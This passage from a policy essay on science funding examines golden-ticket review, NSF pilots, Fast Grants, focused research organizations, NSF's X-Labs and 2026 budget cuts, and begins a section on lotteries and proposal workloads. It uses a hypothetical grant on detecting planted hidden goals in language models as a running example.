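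Feliciani proposes criteria that a funder could check sooner:

- Do reviewers use their tickets?
- Do the tickets go to projects that would otherwise have lost?
- Do those projects have the qualities the funder wanted more of?
- Do reviewers think the option is valuable?

A funder could meet all four without getting better science, but failing either of the first two would show that tickets have no effect.

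Wang's study of rejected conference papers, *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, is some evidence against tickets. As its title suggests, a funder should compare a ticket project with the proposal that just missed the cut-off, which several reviewers thought was good, because the same money could fund either. Still, Wang measured success by citations, which may undervalue the novel work that tickets are meant to rescue.

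Carson and colleagues' experiment also gives golden tickets only partial support. The researchers slightly favored proposals that reviewers disagreed about, but this preference was no stronger when the scores split into two camps, as B's do.

### NSF's pilot

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 directed NSF to consider alternatives to its usual review methods. That November, the Wall Street Journal reported that the agency was planning a golden-ticket pilot. Erwin Gianchandani, head of NSF's new directorate for technology, innovation and partnerships, told Science|Business in January 2023 that NSF was "definitely thinking about it seriously", but declined to give a timetable.

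Gianchandani wanted to try golden tickets on research close to the market, where NSF could soon see which projects succeeded. With basic research, the agency might have to wait 15 to 20 years. This makes sense for a pilot, but reviewers of a nearly finished product may have fewer deep disagreements about premises, so good results there might not carry over to a proposal like the hidden-goals one.

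In September 2023 (Institute for Progress, *September 2023 Update*, 2023), NSF made an agreement with the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, to design and run funding experiments. NSF said the work would cover high-risk proposals and faster decisions, but did not mention golden tickets. A later policy paper, rebuilding.tech's *Experimenting with NIH Funding*, states that the two partners have launched a golden ticket experiment. In July 2026, the head of the White House science office wrote in *Science*, a report to the president, that NSF "has begun piloting golden tickets" in TIP (Kratsios, 2026).

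It is hard to tell what this pilot consists of. Kratsios's only source for it is a news article from early 2023 whose headline describes tickets as "on the cards". *White House Calls for Science Funding Shake-Up* (McKenzie, 2026) repeats the claim but attributes it to the White House report. NSF's public list of the directorate's pilots, *TIP Pilot Efforts*, does not include golden tickets. Feliciani knew of no public report on the pilot as of October 2025.

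Then, on September 10, 2026, Stone wrote that NSF "will experiment" with golden tickets. This commits the whole agency, not just one directorate, but the future tense is odd if a pilot was already running. In the passage on tickets, Stone doesn't set a date, name any programs or say whether a program officer could refuse. Stone does suggest one use beyond risky work, saying that other review methods may be better than ordinary panels at recognizing interdisciplinary projects.

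None of these sources names a program that used golden tickets or gives a result, though NSF may well have tried them on a small scale. The Institute for Progress, an NSF partner, lists golden tickets among the reforms agencies should test.

Kratsios is more confident. The White House report presents the Danish program as a way to rescue breakthroughs and adds that tickets tend to attract better reviewers, without citing evidence for the second claim. It also suggests a good experiment: NIH could randomly choose which panels get tickets, then compare the novelty and citations of the projects they fund. (NIH would first have to deal with a statutory obstacle.)

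An even simpler test is that a panel could record its ranking before any reviewer uses a ticket. Within one round, NSF would know whether reviewers had used their tickets on proposals that would have been funded anyway, which Gianchandani considered a real possibility.

### Favoritism and lost scrutiny

A golden ticket lets a reviewer fund a friend's proposal without the other reviewers' support. Suppose each reviewer has a 2% chance of having a hidden tie to the applicant. With five reviewers, the chance that at least one has a tie is nearly 10%, while the chance that a majority (three or more) do is less than one in ten thousand. Lobbying also gets easier, because an applicant has to win over only one reviewer instead of three.

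Villum's main protection is applicant anonymity, which makes it harder for a reviewer to favor a friend or a famous laboratory. Anonymity works less well in a small field. Few groups study the internal computations of language models, so the enthusiastic reviewer of the hidden-goals proposal might recognize the team from its methods. NSF reviewers normally see who is applying, so to copy the Danish system the agency would have to hide applicants' identities as well as change its voting rule.

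Feliciani suggests making reviewers explain why they expected the proposal to lose and why it should win anyway. This would discourage careless choices and leave a record that the funder could check for conflicts of interest. It wouldn't stop a determined cheat, since an expert can write a persuasive page about a friend's project. Allowing each reviewer only one ticket is probably a better safeguard, because it limits the damage and means that a reviewer who helps a friend gives up the chance to support the best idea.

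A funder could also assign proposals at random, keep reviewers' names secret until the round ends, and then publish which projects won by ticket. Applicants would find it harder to lobby reviewers, and outsiders could look for suspicious patterns afterward.

Personal motives affect ordinary panels too. Martina Röbbecke, one of the evaluators of the Volkswagen Foundation's lottery, describes "not only a conflict of ideas but a conflict of persons" in Times Higher Education's *German funder sees early success in grant-by-lottery trial*. Panels already give individuals a lot of power to block a proposal, as the study by Jerrim and de Vries suggests, and a ticket gives a supporter some power to get one funded.

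Lost scrutiny is harder to answer. Sometimes the other reviewers are right, and the champion has overlooked a fatal flaw. Under NSF's new two-review minimum, a proposal that won by ticket might have had only one written review besides its champion's. The panel summary doesn't count as a review, as guidance from the University of Utah explains. (One enthusiast could also fund harmful research.)

Someone also has to apply the standard of rigor that Stone promises. If the panel does, reviewers who dislike a proposal can regain their veto by calling it insufficiently rigorous, as the theorist could easily do with the hidden-goals proposal.

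A narrower check would work better. Someone other than the champion could ask whether the team can carry out the blind test and whether the test would give a clear answer, but not whether planted goals resemble natural ones. The theorist's objection would remain on file without deciding the outcome.

### What program officers can already do

Gianchandani acknowledged that NSF's program officers can already overrule a panel. The agency has also given its staff special ways to fund risky work since the mid-1980s, when its engineering directorate set up Expedited Awards for Novel Research. According to Robohub, Nam Suh, who ran the directorate, accepted that some of these grants would fail.

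In some ways a program officer is better placed than a reviewer to make this choice, because officers see the whole portfolio and can rescue three divisive proposals in a good year and none in a bad one. DARPA, the US defense research agency, relies on this kind of judgment and lets individual program managers choose projects and assemble teams.

But officers with discretion don't always use it, as NSF's underspent program for risky research showed. Kratsios's explanation is that a failed project can attract criticism from Congress, and a panel works as a "liability shield" for the people who decide. An officer who overrules the panel gives up that protection.

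A ticket could restore some of it, because the officer would be following a published rule and a named expert's written recommendation. The ticket also gives the choice to someone who knows the subject, whereas a program officer may oversee an entire field.

Political pressure could affect both methods. McKenzie reports that at a hearing in July 2026, Democrats in Congress asked whether the White House was overriding NSF's award decisions, and that Kratsios denied the science office had any part in reviewing individual grants. A reviewer's ticket offers little protection from such pressure if more senior officials can still refuse the award.

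A golden ticket could also fail because the program officer can set proposals aside before the panel meets. If reviewers could use their tickets only during or after the discussion, a divisive proposal with a low average might be set aside before anyone could use a ticket on it. NSF could avoid this by letting reviewers use a ticket when they submit their written reviews, or on any proposal the officer has set aside.

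## What did Fast Grants show about deciding in days?

A golden ticket can get a proposal funded that would otherwise be rejected, but the applicant still waits as long as everyone else. Fast Grants, a private program for COVID-19 research, also let an application succeed on the support of one or two enthusiastic reviewers, and it gave its first answers within 48 hours.

Fast Grants began with a five-minute call in March 2020 between the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe (Stiffman, 2023, *How a 5-minute phone call between a millennial billionaire and an economist*). Patrick Hsu, a bioengineer at Berkeley, was the third founder. The three had learned that leading virologists were stuck waiting to hear whether they could spend their existing grants on the new virus.

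Fast Grants opened for applications about ten days after its founders had the idea. The announcement, Marginal Revolution's *Fast Grants against Covid-19, an extension of Emergent Ventures* (2020), promised a little over $10 million. The founders eventually raised more than $50 million, mostly from technology billionaires such as Jack Dorsey, Elon Musk and the Collison brothers, and made more than 260 grants, averaging roughly $190,000 each.

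### A few minutes per application

The rules in Fast Grants' *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science* were simple. Applicants had to run a laboratory or research program at an academic institution and already be working on something that could help with the pandemic within six months. They could ask for $10,000 to $500,000. Reviewers favored cheap projects that would produce results quickly.

The founders describe the process in *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (2021), published by the venture capital firm a16z. The application form took less than 30 minutes. The founders expected a few hundred applications but received 4,000 in the first week and more than 6,000 in all. They recruited 20 mostly early-career reviewers from top universities and laboratories. At least three reviewers read every winning application, but they didn't have to agree. The founders wanted projects that at least one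 or two reviewers thought were very much worth funding. The reviewers' recommendations went to Emergent Ventures, an existing grant program at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, which ran Fast Grants.

Each reviewer worked perhaps 20 to 40 hours, or 400 to 800 hours in total. For 6,000 applications, that is four to eight minutes per application. *COVID 'Fast Grants' sped up pandemic science* (2021), a news article in *Nature*, reports that three reviewers read every application. If so, each reading took less than three minutes on average.

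Fast Grants could let one supporter carry an application and still be selective, because it had money for only about 4% of applications. If a single strong yes from any of three independent reviewers had been enough, each reviewer could have given a strong yes to only about one application in 70.

Winners had few obligations. They sent a one-paragraph update each month for six months and posted their papers publicly. They could switch to other COVID-19 research if their plans changed.

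The program made more than 130 grants on the 48-hour schedule and then slowed down. For the second call, in July 2020, the founders allowed 14 days for decisions, because many of the obvious projects were already under way and the remaining choices needed more thought.

### Asking the winners

In the founders' survey of recipients, 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant (*Nature* gives 67%). Another 32% said the grant sped it up by a few months.

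Only about 80 of the roughly 260 recipients answered. Depending on what the others would have said, the share of all recipients who would say their work depended on the grant could be anywhere from about 20% to 89%. Those who answered also had a reason to overstate the grant's importance, since they were reporting to their funders, and they could only guess what would have happened without it. The founders admit that most recipients might have eventually found the money elsewhere, and they estimate more modestly that the grants sped up some important work by perhaps six months.

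Following up on the more than 5,700 rejected applications could help answer the question, but nobody seems to have asked the researchers who narrowly missed a grant whether they did the work anyway. If most of them did, the 64% figure is too high.

The founders also asked what recipients would do if they could spend all their existing funding as they liked. Of those who answered, 78% said they would change their research program "a lot", 81% said their programs would become more ambitious, and 44% said they would pursue more hypotheses that others think unlikely.

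These answers raise a real complaint about ordinary grants, but it concerns freedom rather than speed. A funder could take a year to decide and still attach no conditions. Fast Grants decided quickly but paid only for COVID-19 research. Collison's next big venture in science funding, the Arc Institute, relies much more on freedom than on speed. According to Stiffman, it builds on lessons from Fast Grants and gives scientists eight years of money that isn't tied to a project. Its donors pledged $650 million.

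### What the grants paid for

The best-known success is SalivaDirect, a Yale team that showed saliva tests could work as well as swabs from deep in the nose, at a time when swabs and trained staff were scarce. The team could not get money quickly enough from its own school. Fast Grants also paid several laboratories to track new variants, which the founders say helped raise US surveillance sequencing about sixfold around the start of 2021. Another grant helped Addgene, a nonprofit that supplies materials to biology laboratories, keep operating through the lockdowns. By mid-2021, researchers had credited the program in about 356 papers.

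The founders funded several drug trials in the US, but very few took place, typically because university ethics boards and other offices were slow to approve them. In one that went ahead, an early analysis suggested that a common generic drug, probably the antidepressant fluvoxamine, might cut hospitalizations by about 40%. In 2022 the US drug regulator declined to authorize fluvoxamine for COVID-19, and later trials found no clear benefit.

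The founders say many other grants seem to have led to nothing useful, which they consider normal for any funder that takes risks. They also say that vaccines mattered most and that Fast Grants didn't change the vaccine timeline.

There seems to be no independent evaluation of Fast Grants. In the *Nature* article, Shahar Avin, whose lottery simulations favored exploration, said it was not yet known whether the projects' results would match those of conventional grants in quality and impact. Kratsios tells the president that a private program with 48-hour decisions and 30-minute applications worked "without any significant sacrifice to scientific quality". That may be true, but the evidence so far is a survey of winners and a list of successes chosen by the founders.

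### Did it take a pandemic?

Several unusual conditions helped Fast Grants decide in days. Reviewers and donors were willing to set other things aside, and some donors gave seven-figure sums without ever speaking to the founders. All the applications were about one virus, so 20 biomedical reviewers could cover the field. The applicants already had laboratories, staff and a track record, so other institutions had done much of the vetting. The money was also private. Donna Ginther, an economist quoted in *Nature*, says public funders tolerate failure much less because they are spending taxpayers' money.

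The emergency alone didn't make funding fast, since many universities and agencies carried on at close to their usual pace. But a public agency could also move quickly. The Federation of American Scientists points out that NIH set up RADx, a program to develop coronavirus tests, with a much faster approval process. In Research Money's *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results*, Cowen draws the fairly narrow lesson that science funding can be better and faster "in times of emergency".

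Impetus Grants is a useful test of that qualification because it funds research on aging, where no sudden crisis sets the deadline. Martin Borch Jensen, a biologist, started it in 2021 after hearing Collison describe Fast Grants. First-round applications were less than a page long, and most decisions took less than three weeks, according to Impetus Grants' *Results of round 1*. The program had paid out $26 million in 98 grants by the time of FAS's *An interview with Martin Borch Jensen, Co-founder of Gordian Biotechnology*. Its total has since reached $34 million, and it has closed its third round.

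So a funder can decide in weeks outside a pandemic, but Impetus still had private donors, a narrow field and carefully chosen reviewers. Borch Jensen says finding the right reviewers was the hardest part. He thinks the program will probably produce more breakthroughs than the same money awarded in the traditional way, and perhaps more failures. To make the failures visible, Impetus arranged for a journal on aging to publish its grantees' negative results in a special issue. Fast Grants had nothing similar except its rule on posting papers.

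### Speed against scrutiny

How much checking a funder should give up depends on how much value a project loses when it is delayed. Suppose a two-day reading picks a worthwhile project 50% of the time, and a six-month review does so 60% of the time. The slow review is better only if the delay destroys less than a sixth of a project's value. A saliva test that arrived six months late in 2020 would have lost far more than that. The hidden-goals experiment would probably lose less, unless the models it studies go out of date before it starts.

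The founders doubt that more reviewing time would have changed many of their decisions, but they didn't test this. They say they were trying to find promising projects quickly "rather than to optimize for perfection or fairness".

Reviewers with only a few minutes may also be easily swayed by a famous laboratory's reputation. The founders had hoped to find good work outside the most prestigious universities and did not score applicants' institutions, but a large share of the grants still went to the top twenty universities. This may also be because those universities had more people already working on coronaviruses in April 2020, which the rules required of applicants.

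Impetus tried to avoid the problem by hiding applicants' identities while reviewers judged how important an idea was. Almost a quarter of its awards went to graduate students and postdocs. Fast Grants didn't let them apply, so comparing the two programs doesn't show how much anonymity helped.

Favoritism is also a risk. The public list of Fast Grants recipients includes Hsu, one of the founders, for work on signs doctors could use to diagnose COVID-19. He may have had no part in that decision, but the conditions on the program's page include nothing about conflicts of interest. A public agency could hardly run a grant program without rules on them.

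Rejected applicants also lose feedback. Reviewers who spend four to eight minutes on each application have no time to write the kind of comments that NSF's unsuccessful applicants get. The hidden-goals team would want to know whether it was rejected because of the theorist's objection or because a reviewer skimmed the first page. But it could apply again after half an hour's work.

The most basic limit is the size of the grants. Fast Grants spent about a thousandth of what NIH spends on research in one year, and its recipients mostly added the money to laboratories that other funders had built. Borch Jensen accepts this dependence on other funders and wants Impetus to fund bold ideas only until they have enough data to win NIH money. If the NIH panel then dislikes an idea as much as it would have without the data, the quick grant has only postponed the rejection. For the hidden-goals team,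 though, a successful trial with ten models might persuade a skeptical panel that the inspectors can find something, even if it didn't persuade the panel that planted goals resemble natural ones.

### NSF's unused head start

NSF made small, quick grants long before the pandemic. Its Small Grants for Exploratory Research program funded risky research from 1990 to 2006 but underspent its budget. *Evaluating Transformative Research Programmes* (Wagner and Alexander, 2013) describes an evaluation of the program that a nonprofit research company carried out for NSF. According to FAS's summary, the program made nearly 5,000 grants averaging about $54,000, and more than 10% of the projects had transformative results.

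On those figures, NSF spent at most about $540,000 per transformative project, less than the hidden-goals team wants for one experiment. This may be good value, though it is hard to be sure without knowing what share of NSF's ordinary grants would have met the same definition.

Staff have also underused its successors, EAGER and RAPID. When the two programs replaced it in 2009, NSF's director urged program officers to spend up to 5% of their budgets on them. Good Science Project's *A Decade of Small, Fast Grants at the NSF* reports that combined spending on the two stayed below 3% of the agency's budget even in 2020, when COVID-19 pushed up RAPID spending, and then declined. Kratsios adds that decisions often come late.

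The short grants that Stone promised build on these two programs. In August 2026 NSF also encouraged researchers to use its existing quick grants more, and one of the new calls, on computing with waves, may fund exploratory projects through EAGER, according to the University of Kentucky. NSF doesn't seem to have published figures yet on how many people have applied or how long they waited.

Encouraging applicants may not be enough, because program officers have been the ones holding back. With EAGER, they have no panel to share the work or the blame, and NSF is short of staff. The Good Science Project essay suggests hiring managers whose only job is to give out small, fast grants. Its author runs a nonprofit that has made about 250 grants in three years with one half-time employee and a few dozen scientists who choose the projects. Most of those grants are under $10,000, so NSF would need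 more checks for its much larger EAGER awards.

NSF also plans to test whether faster funding improves the quality and ambition of research. Faherty (2026), in *New Science's Report on the NSF*, argues that nobody can properly judge most proposed NSF reforms without such experiments, and that science has no widely accepted measure of quality to judge them by. Results will take years, but in the meantime NSF could give the same short proposals to a quick reader and to a full panel, without telling either what the other decided, and count how often they disagree.

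## When does a project need a focused research organization instead of a grant?

Fast grants mostly add money to existing laboratories, but some projects need a new laboratory with engineers as well as scientists and a budget far larger than an ordinary grant.

Suppose neuroscientists want to make brain mapping a hundred times cheaper. A university lab is a poor place for that work because students need their own papers and few professors get promoted for maintaining a tool others use. A company could hire the engineers but would want to sell the result or keep it secret. The original proposal for focused research organizations (FROs), published by FAS, similarly argues that academic careers discourage large teams and projects with few publishable results, and that companies can't profit from public goods.

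Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques developed the idea of the focused research organization (FRO) in 2020 and hoped federal agencies would pay for it. The agencies weren't ready, according to *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* (Correa, 2026), so private donors went first. *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups*, a *Nature* article by Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues, describes an organization with full-time scientists, engineers and executives and a budget of $20 million to $100 million over about five years. The organization would commit in advance to milestones, such as making a measurement system's resolution ten times better.

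In 2021 Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research, a nonprofit that launches FROs and helps run them. *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (Marblestone and Gamick, 2025) describes what they look for in a project. The project must produce something that makes important new experiments possible, and it must need only 10 to 30 full-time staff, $20 million to $50 million and three to seven years. No existing kind of institution should be able to do it.

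By these standards, most research doesn't need an FRO, as Marblestone and Gamick say themselves. The hidden-goals experiment is small enough for a grant, and hiring 20 people for five years would be risky while experts still disagree about its premise. An FRO suits expensive, well-defined work, which is often not the work that divides reviewers. Drawing on experience building an FRO, hhlee writes in *Building Science Under Real Constraints* that small teams are better for some speculative ideas because they can quickly abandon a direction that isn't working.

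### What Convergent has built

Convergent Research has raised almost $400 million from more than 30 donors and institutions and launched almost a dozen FROs. That is roughly $35 million per FRO, including Convergent's own expenses.

One focused research organization, E11 Bio, is building an imaging system meant to cut the cost of mapping the brain's wiring a hundredfold. Another, the Parallel Squared Technology Institute, works on proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins. Marblestone and Gamick report that its methods let researchers analyze nearly 30 times as many samples in parallel. Correa describes what is probably the same advance as a 27-fold reduction in cost. The two figures are equivalent only if machine time accounts for nearly all the cost of an analysis, but laboratories also pay for staff and sample preparation.

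A third, [C]Worthy, models how much carbon dioxide the ocean would absorb if people made seawater more alkaline. It worked with an established climate-data nonprofit to publish its models. Correa counts a global atlas of the method among FROs' results so far.

Convergent also backed Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Lean has become important for AI work on mathematics, and Marblestone and Gamick present it as an early sign that they chose well. But Lean already existed when Convergent picked it, so some of its success would probably have come without Convergent's support.

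The founders initially feared that good scientists wouldn't give up academic freedom or company shares to work in a tightly managed team, but department chairs and leaders of corporate laboratories have joined. For milestones, Convergent first copied the fixed numerical targets that DARPA writes into its contracts, but found that nobody could set the right ones years ahead. Its FROs now keep one long-term goal, revise their near-term targets several times a year, and set points at which they will stop if the premise turns out to be wrong.

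An FRO also needs people to use its tool. A university team can publish a proof of concept and move on, but Convergent considers an FRO successful only if its tool changes how a whole field works. Each FRO therefore plans early for what happens when its money runs out. A permanent nonprofit, a government program or a company might take over the tool.

### NSF's version

NSF launched X-Labs on May 14, 2026 (Buntz, 2026, *NSF bets $1.5B on X-Labs initiative to fund 'generational breakthrough'*). It promised independent research teams up to $1.5 billion over ten years, starting with scientific instruments and quantum systems. It added three more topics in September.

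The name "X-Labs" comes from *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding*, a proposal on rebuilding.tech by Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress. It called for 20 labs, each receiving $10 million to $50 million a year from the existing budgets of three agencies. That would cost $200 million to $1 billion a year, compared with an average of $150 million under NSF's plan.

| | Hidden-goals grant | Convergent's FROs | NSF X-Lab |
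|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $600,000 in total | $20–50 million in total | up to $1.5 million for planning, then $10–50 million a year |
| Length | 3 years | 3–7 years | about 5 to 7 years, if it passes every review |
| Team | two professors and their students | 10–30 full-time staff | full-time leaders and mostly full-time staff |
| Main product | a test result | a public tool or dataset | a technology that others can build on |

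An X-Lab can therefore spend in one year what an FRO spends in its lifetime. X-Labs are also more commercial, since NSF wants them to develop technologies until private investors will take over. Each lab owns its inventions, though it must plan for wide access to them. The case for FROs was that some valuable work will never attract private investors. NSF partly addresses this by excluding technologies that already have substantial private investment.

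NSF also excludes proposals whose main purpose is to build a testbed, which would probably rule out a shared library of deliberately altered models for research on hidden goals.

### Paying for milestones

NSF funds X-Labs through other transaction agreements, which are neither grants nor ordinary government purchasing contracts. The rules for those don't apply, so NSF and each team can negotiate their own terms. Congress gave NSF the power to use these agreements in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, for work connected to its technology directorate. NSF (2026) says in slides for applicants that it will release money only after a team documents that it has met a milestone.

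Under NSF's solicitation, a full-scale lab gets regular payments for its quarterly reports and substantially larger ones for milestones that show measurable technical progress. Suppose a lab spends $20 million a year, and NSF agrees to pay $4 million for the year's reports and $4 million for each of four technical milestones. If the lab misses one technical milestone, it is $4 million short and still has the same staff to pay.

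A lab in that position has a reason to promise only what it is sure it can deliver. NSF tries to prevent this by asking for ambitious milestones, allowing teams to renegotiate them, and saying that a lab can miss some and still get its funding renewed. This is similar to what Convergent learned about milestones, but it makes a lab's funding depend on how flexible NSF's staff are in practice.

In return, the labs get unusual independence. A parent institution may not control a lab's spending, hiring, inventions or research direction, and the lab should be able to make decisions in days. NSF later softened these requirements and now treats them as a guide rather than strict rules, according to R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*. When R&D World wrote about the program in the summer of 2026, NSF hadn't said how many teams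 it would fund or what criteria it would use to choose the full-scale labs.

### The first seven teams

On December 7, 2026, NSF named seven teams it intends to fund under the instruments topic. One of them, Theia Labs, is hosted by Convergent Research and wants to map proteins and sugars inside tissue one molecule at a time. Another, at MIT, is developing microscopes that use AI to read the state of living cells from light. Qualla Labs, a University of Chicago spinout that uses fluorescent proteins as quantum sensors, leads a third team.

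More than 300 applicants competed, according to the Chicago Quantum Exchange, which hosts the Qualla team. That puts the success rate at about 2%, lower than at Fast Grants.

The seven teams still have to negotiate their contracts, and each can receive at most $1.5 million for now. The total is up to $10.5 million, less than 1% of the money NSF has promised. After a planning phase of about nine months, NSF will decide which teams become full-scale labs. It plans to start the quantum labs in September 2027.

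### Cuts to other programs

NSF was cutting its ordinary programs while it set up X-Labs. *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say* (Mervis, 2026) reported in June that hundreds of basic science programs were losing 20% to 30% or more of their budgets for the year, although NSF's total budget had fallen by only 3%. According to a memo dated June 18, one unit in the mathematics and physical sciences directorate had lost 30% of its budget of about $260 million. The memo also instructed program managers to pull back awards they had already recommended and not to tell researchers about the changes, according to van Deelen (2026). The biology directorate lost $200 million.

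Congress had told NSF not to cut any directorate by more than 5% from its 2024 level (*The shrinking NSF support for the physical sciences*, Physics Today, 2026). The limit applies to whole directorates, so a 30% cut to one unit might not break it, but cuts that large across many units would.

The number of new grants fell sharply too. Grant Witness, a group that tracks federal research grants, reports in *The NSF is on Track for its Worst Year in Generations* (2026) that NSF's new awards for the fiscal year came to less than $1 billion by mid-June, or 12% of its budget. NSF made up some of the difference over the summer. *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* ("New NSF grants at their lowest in 40 years"; 文, 2026) summarizes a *Nature* report that projected about 6,100 new grants by the end of September, which would be about 30% fewer than the year before and 46% below the 2021–2024 average.

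Mervis's unnamed sources suspected that NSF was making the cuts to pay for X-Labs. Correa denies this and says the money comes from the technology directorate's own budget. He helped champion FROs, so he isn't neutral, but the figures mostly support him. X-Labs should cost about $150 million a year on average, far too little to explain the shortfall.

A different initiative, Grand Research Challenges, explains more of the drop in NSF grants. NSF put $1 billion of its 2026 budget into a central account that its core programs couldn't use. One NSF employee told *Nature* that most of this money was for Grand Research Challenges, which covers fields such as advanced materials and AI. The American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2026) also cites *Nature* for the view that this was the main reason for the drop. By October the amount withheld had reached $1.4 billion, about a fifth of NSF's main research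 budget, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026).

NSF also used to spread payments for many grants over several years, but now it usually pays the full amount at the start. Suppose a program has $3 million a year and makes three-year grants of $600,000. If it pays each grant in yearly installments of $200,000, it can support 15 grants at a time and start five new ones each year. If it switches to paying in full at the start, it can still start five a year once the older grants are paid off. Until then, it has to make fewer new grants for a few years, even if its budget stays the same.

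Van Deelen reports that the 2026 budget included no funding for X-Labs, so the technology directorate presumably had to give up other plans to fund them. NSF can spend its 2026 money until September 2027, when the first full-scale quantum labs are due to start, so some of the withheld funds could still go to those labs.

Neal Lane, a former NSF director, called X-Labs a "terrible idea" in Physics World because he thinks the administration is pushing NSF toward marketable products at the expense of basic research. His objection is to NSF's priorities and would apply even if independent labs worked well.

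### Someone still has to choose

NSF's reviewers choose among X-Lab proposals much as a grant panel does, but each choice can commit far more money. $1.5 billion would fund five full-scale labs if each received the maximum of $50 million a year for six years, or about 37 if each had the smallest budget and shortest phase.

One lab at the maximum would cost $300 million, as much as 500 hidden-goals grants. If 1% of such grants lead to a major discovery, 500 of them would produce five on average. A lab with a 50% chance of success would match that only if its success were worth ten of those discoveries. Most tools don't change a whole field, but one that does, as cheap DNA sequencing did, could easily be worth that much.

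Convergent looks for projects by asking scientists what is holding their field back. Marblestone and Gamick estimate that there are 100 to 200 gaps an FRO could fill. Filling them all would cost $2 billion to $10 billion at typical FRO budgets. Convergent has raised a small fraction of that, so which gaps come first depends on its own judgment and its donors' interests. A rich, enthusiastic donor can act much like a reviewer with a golden ticket, single-handedly starting an organization that most experts would have turned down.

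Convergent also takes open applications. It worked with ARIA, a British agency for ambitious research, to review nearly 100 applications and choose five teams for a six-month residency, including one working on hardware for governing AI. Marblestone and Gamick expected the residency to produce at least one new FRO.

NSF chooses X-Labs in two steps. Its evaluators first read proposals of up to eight pages, weighing the team and the mission roughly equally. Invited teams then present to outside experts and federal employees, who write separate reviews. NSF staff use these reviews to rank the proposals, and a contracting official makes the final choice, aiming for a balanced group. Reviewers don't have to agree, but a divisive proposal could still rank below a safe one.

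The planning phase is the best protection against a bad choice, because NSF can spend $1.5 million on a team before committing up to $300 million. In *A New Model for Science Funding*, an interview with Ruiz (2026), Adam Russell, who runs X-Labs, describes the phase's purpose as getting from "disbelief to doubt". But many of the required products are plans for budgets, governance and intellectual property. Unless NSF also requires a hard technical test, a team could write excellent plans in nine months without learning whether its central idea works.

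### Would grants have done as well?

NSF calls X-Labs a test of the "experimental hypothesis" that independent full-time teams will develop breakthrough technologies faster. The solicitation doesn't set up a comparison group, so it is unclear what the teams' speed would be compared with. Correa notes that Pierre Azoulay, whose work with Greenblatt found that NIH renewed risky grants less often, doubts that government funding is the right way to expand independent labs.

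The published case for FROs rests mainly on successes chosen by their founders and supporters. Some of these look impressive, but fields also improve without FROs. Marblestone and Gamick note that the cost of sequencing a million DNA letters fell from over $5,000 to less than a penny in about twenty years, through a mix of public projects, university research and industry. At that pace, costs fall 27-fold in about five years. Proteomics may well have been improving more slowly than that before Parallel Squared began, and a fair evaluation would measure its earlier rate of improvement.

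A funder could also give the same target and the same money to an FRO and to a group of university laboratories, and see which reaches the target first. FROs are easier to test this way than ordinary research because they state their goals in advance. The funder would also have to count how many outside researchers use each result, since a team can meet a technical target by building a tool that nobody wants.

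One such contest would provide little evidence about whether FROs work better than grants. If half of FROs and a fifth of comparable grant-funded projects reached their goals, a funder would need about 39 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Convergent and NSF together have fewer than 20 FROs, and NSF has promised only planning money to its seven.

NSF has more than 300 proposals for the instruments topic alone, each with a stated goal. It could start by following the teams that reached the oral presentations and lost, to learn how many built their instruments anyway with ordinary grants or private money.

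## Do lotteries save applicants work or attract more applications?

NSF chose seven X-Lab teams from more than 300, so over 290 teams wrote proposals and got no funding. Supporters of lotteries often argue that a draw would reduce this wasted work, because applicants would spend less time polishing proposals if the final choice were random. But easier applications and better odds could also attract more applicants.

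### How much work goes into a proposal?

American reformers often cite two numbers that need some explanation. Sharma, Watney and colleagues (2022) write in *Piloting and Evaluating NSF Science Lottery Grants* that researchers spend an average of 116 hours on each NSF proposal and submit about 2.3 proposals for every award.

The 116 hours come from *To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015), which surveyed 113 astronomers and 82 psychologists in late 2012 about their latest proposal to NASA, NIH or NSF. Only 90 of the 195 proposals had gone to NSF. The figure covers only the lead researcher's time, and co-investigators added another 55 hours.

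The 2.3 proposals come from NSF itself. According to NSF (2017), it is the average number of research proposals an investigator submits before receiving one award, so it presumably leaves out people who never win. From 2014 to 2016, 62% of applicants won nothing. In 2016 NSF handled 41,034 research proposals and made 8,782 awards, or about 4.7 proposals per award. At 171 hours each, that is roughly 800 hours of work for every award, three times what the reformers' two numbers imply. (Totals for all types of proposal in 2024 give a ratio of about 3.6.)

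Sharma and colleagues also claim that proposal writing takes nearly 45% of researchers' time. That looks far too high, since 2.3 proposals at 116 hours each would take about 13% of a 2,000-hour working year.

The newest estimate comes from Britain, where Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, surveyed people involved in four schemes at two research councils. Lead applicants spent a median of 25 days on a proposal. The whole process cost the equivalent of 13% of the money awarded, and applicants bore 89% of that cost. Only 11% of those invited responded, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. In Austrian energy research, Schweiger (2023), in *Can't We Do Better?*, found that applicants together spend about 300 person-days on proposals for each one that wins.

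Some of this work is useful. In the British survey, 80% of applicants said applying had helped sharpen their thinking. But von Hippel and von Hippel found no relation between the hours people spent and whether they won funding. That may mean extra polishing achieves little, or that people with weaker ideas need longer to make them presentable.

### Why a contest wastes effort

Gross and Bergstrom (2018), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, give the main theoretical argument that lotteries save work. In their model, each scientist has a project of scientific value *v* and decides how strong a proposal to write. The funder can't see *v*, so it ranks the proposals. Writing takes time away from research, though scientists recoup a fraction *k* of the cost by sharpening their ideas. Each scientist chooses the strength that maximizes

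(*v*₀ + *v*) × chance of funding − (1 − *k*) × cost of writing

where *v*₀ is a private reward such as promotion. The funder wants the most valuable research, minus the research that scientists give up to write proposals.

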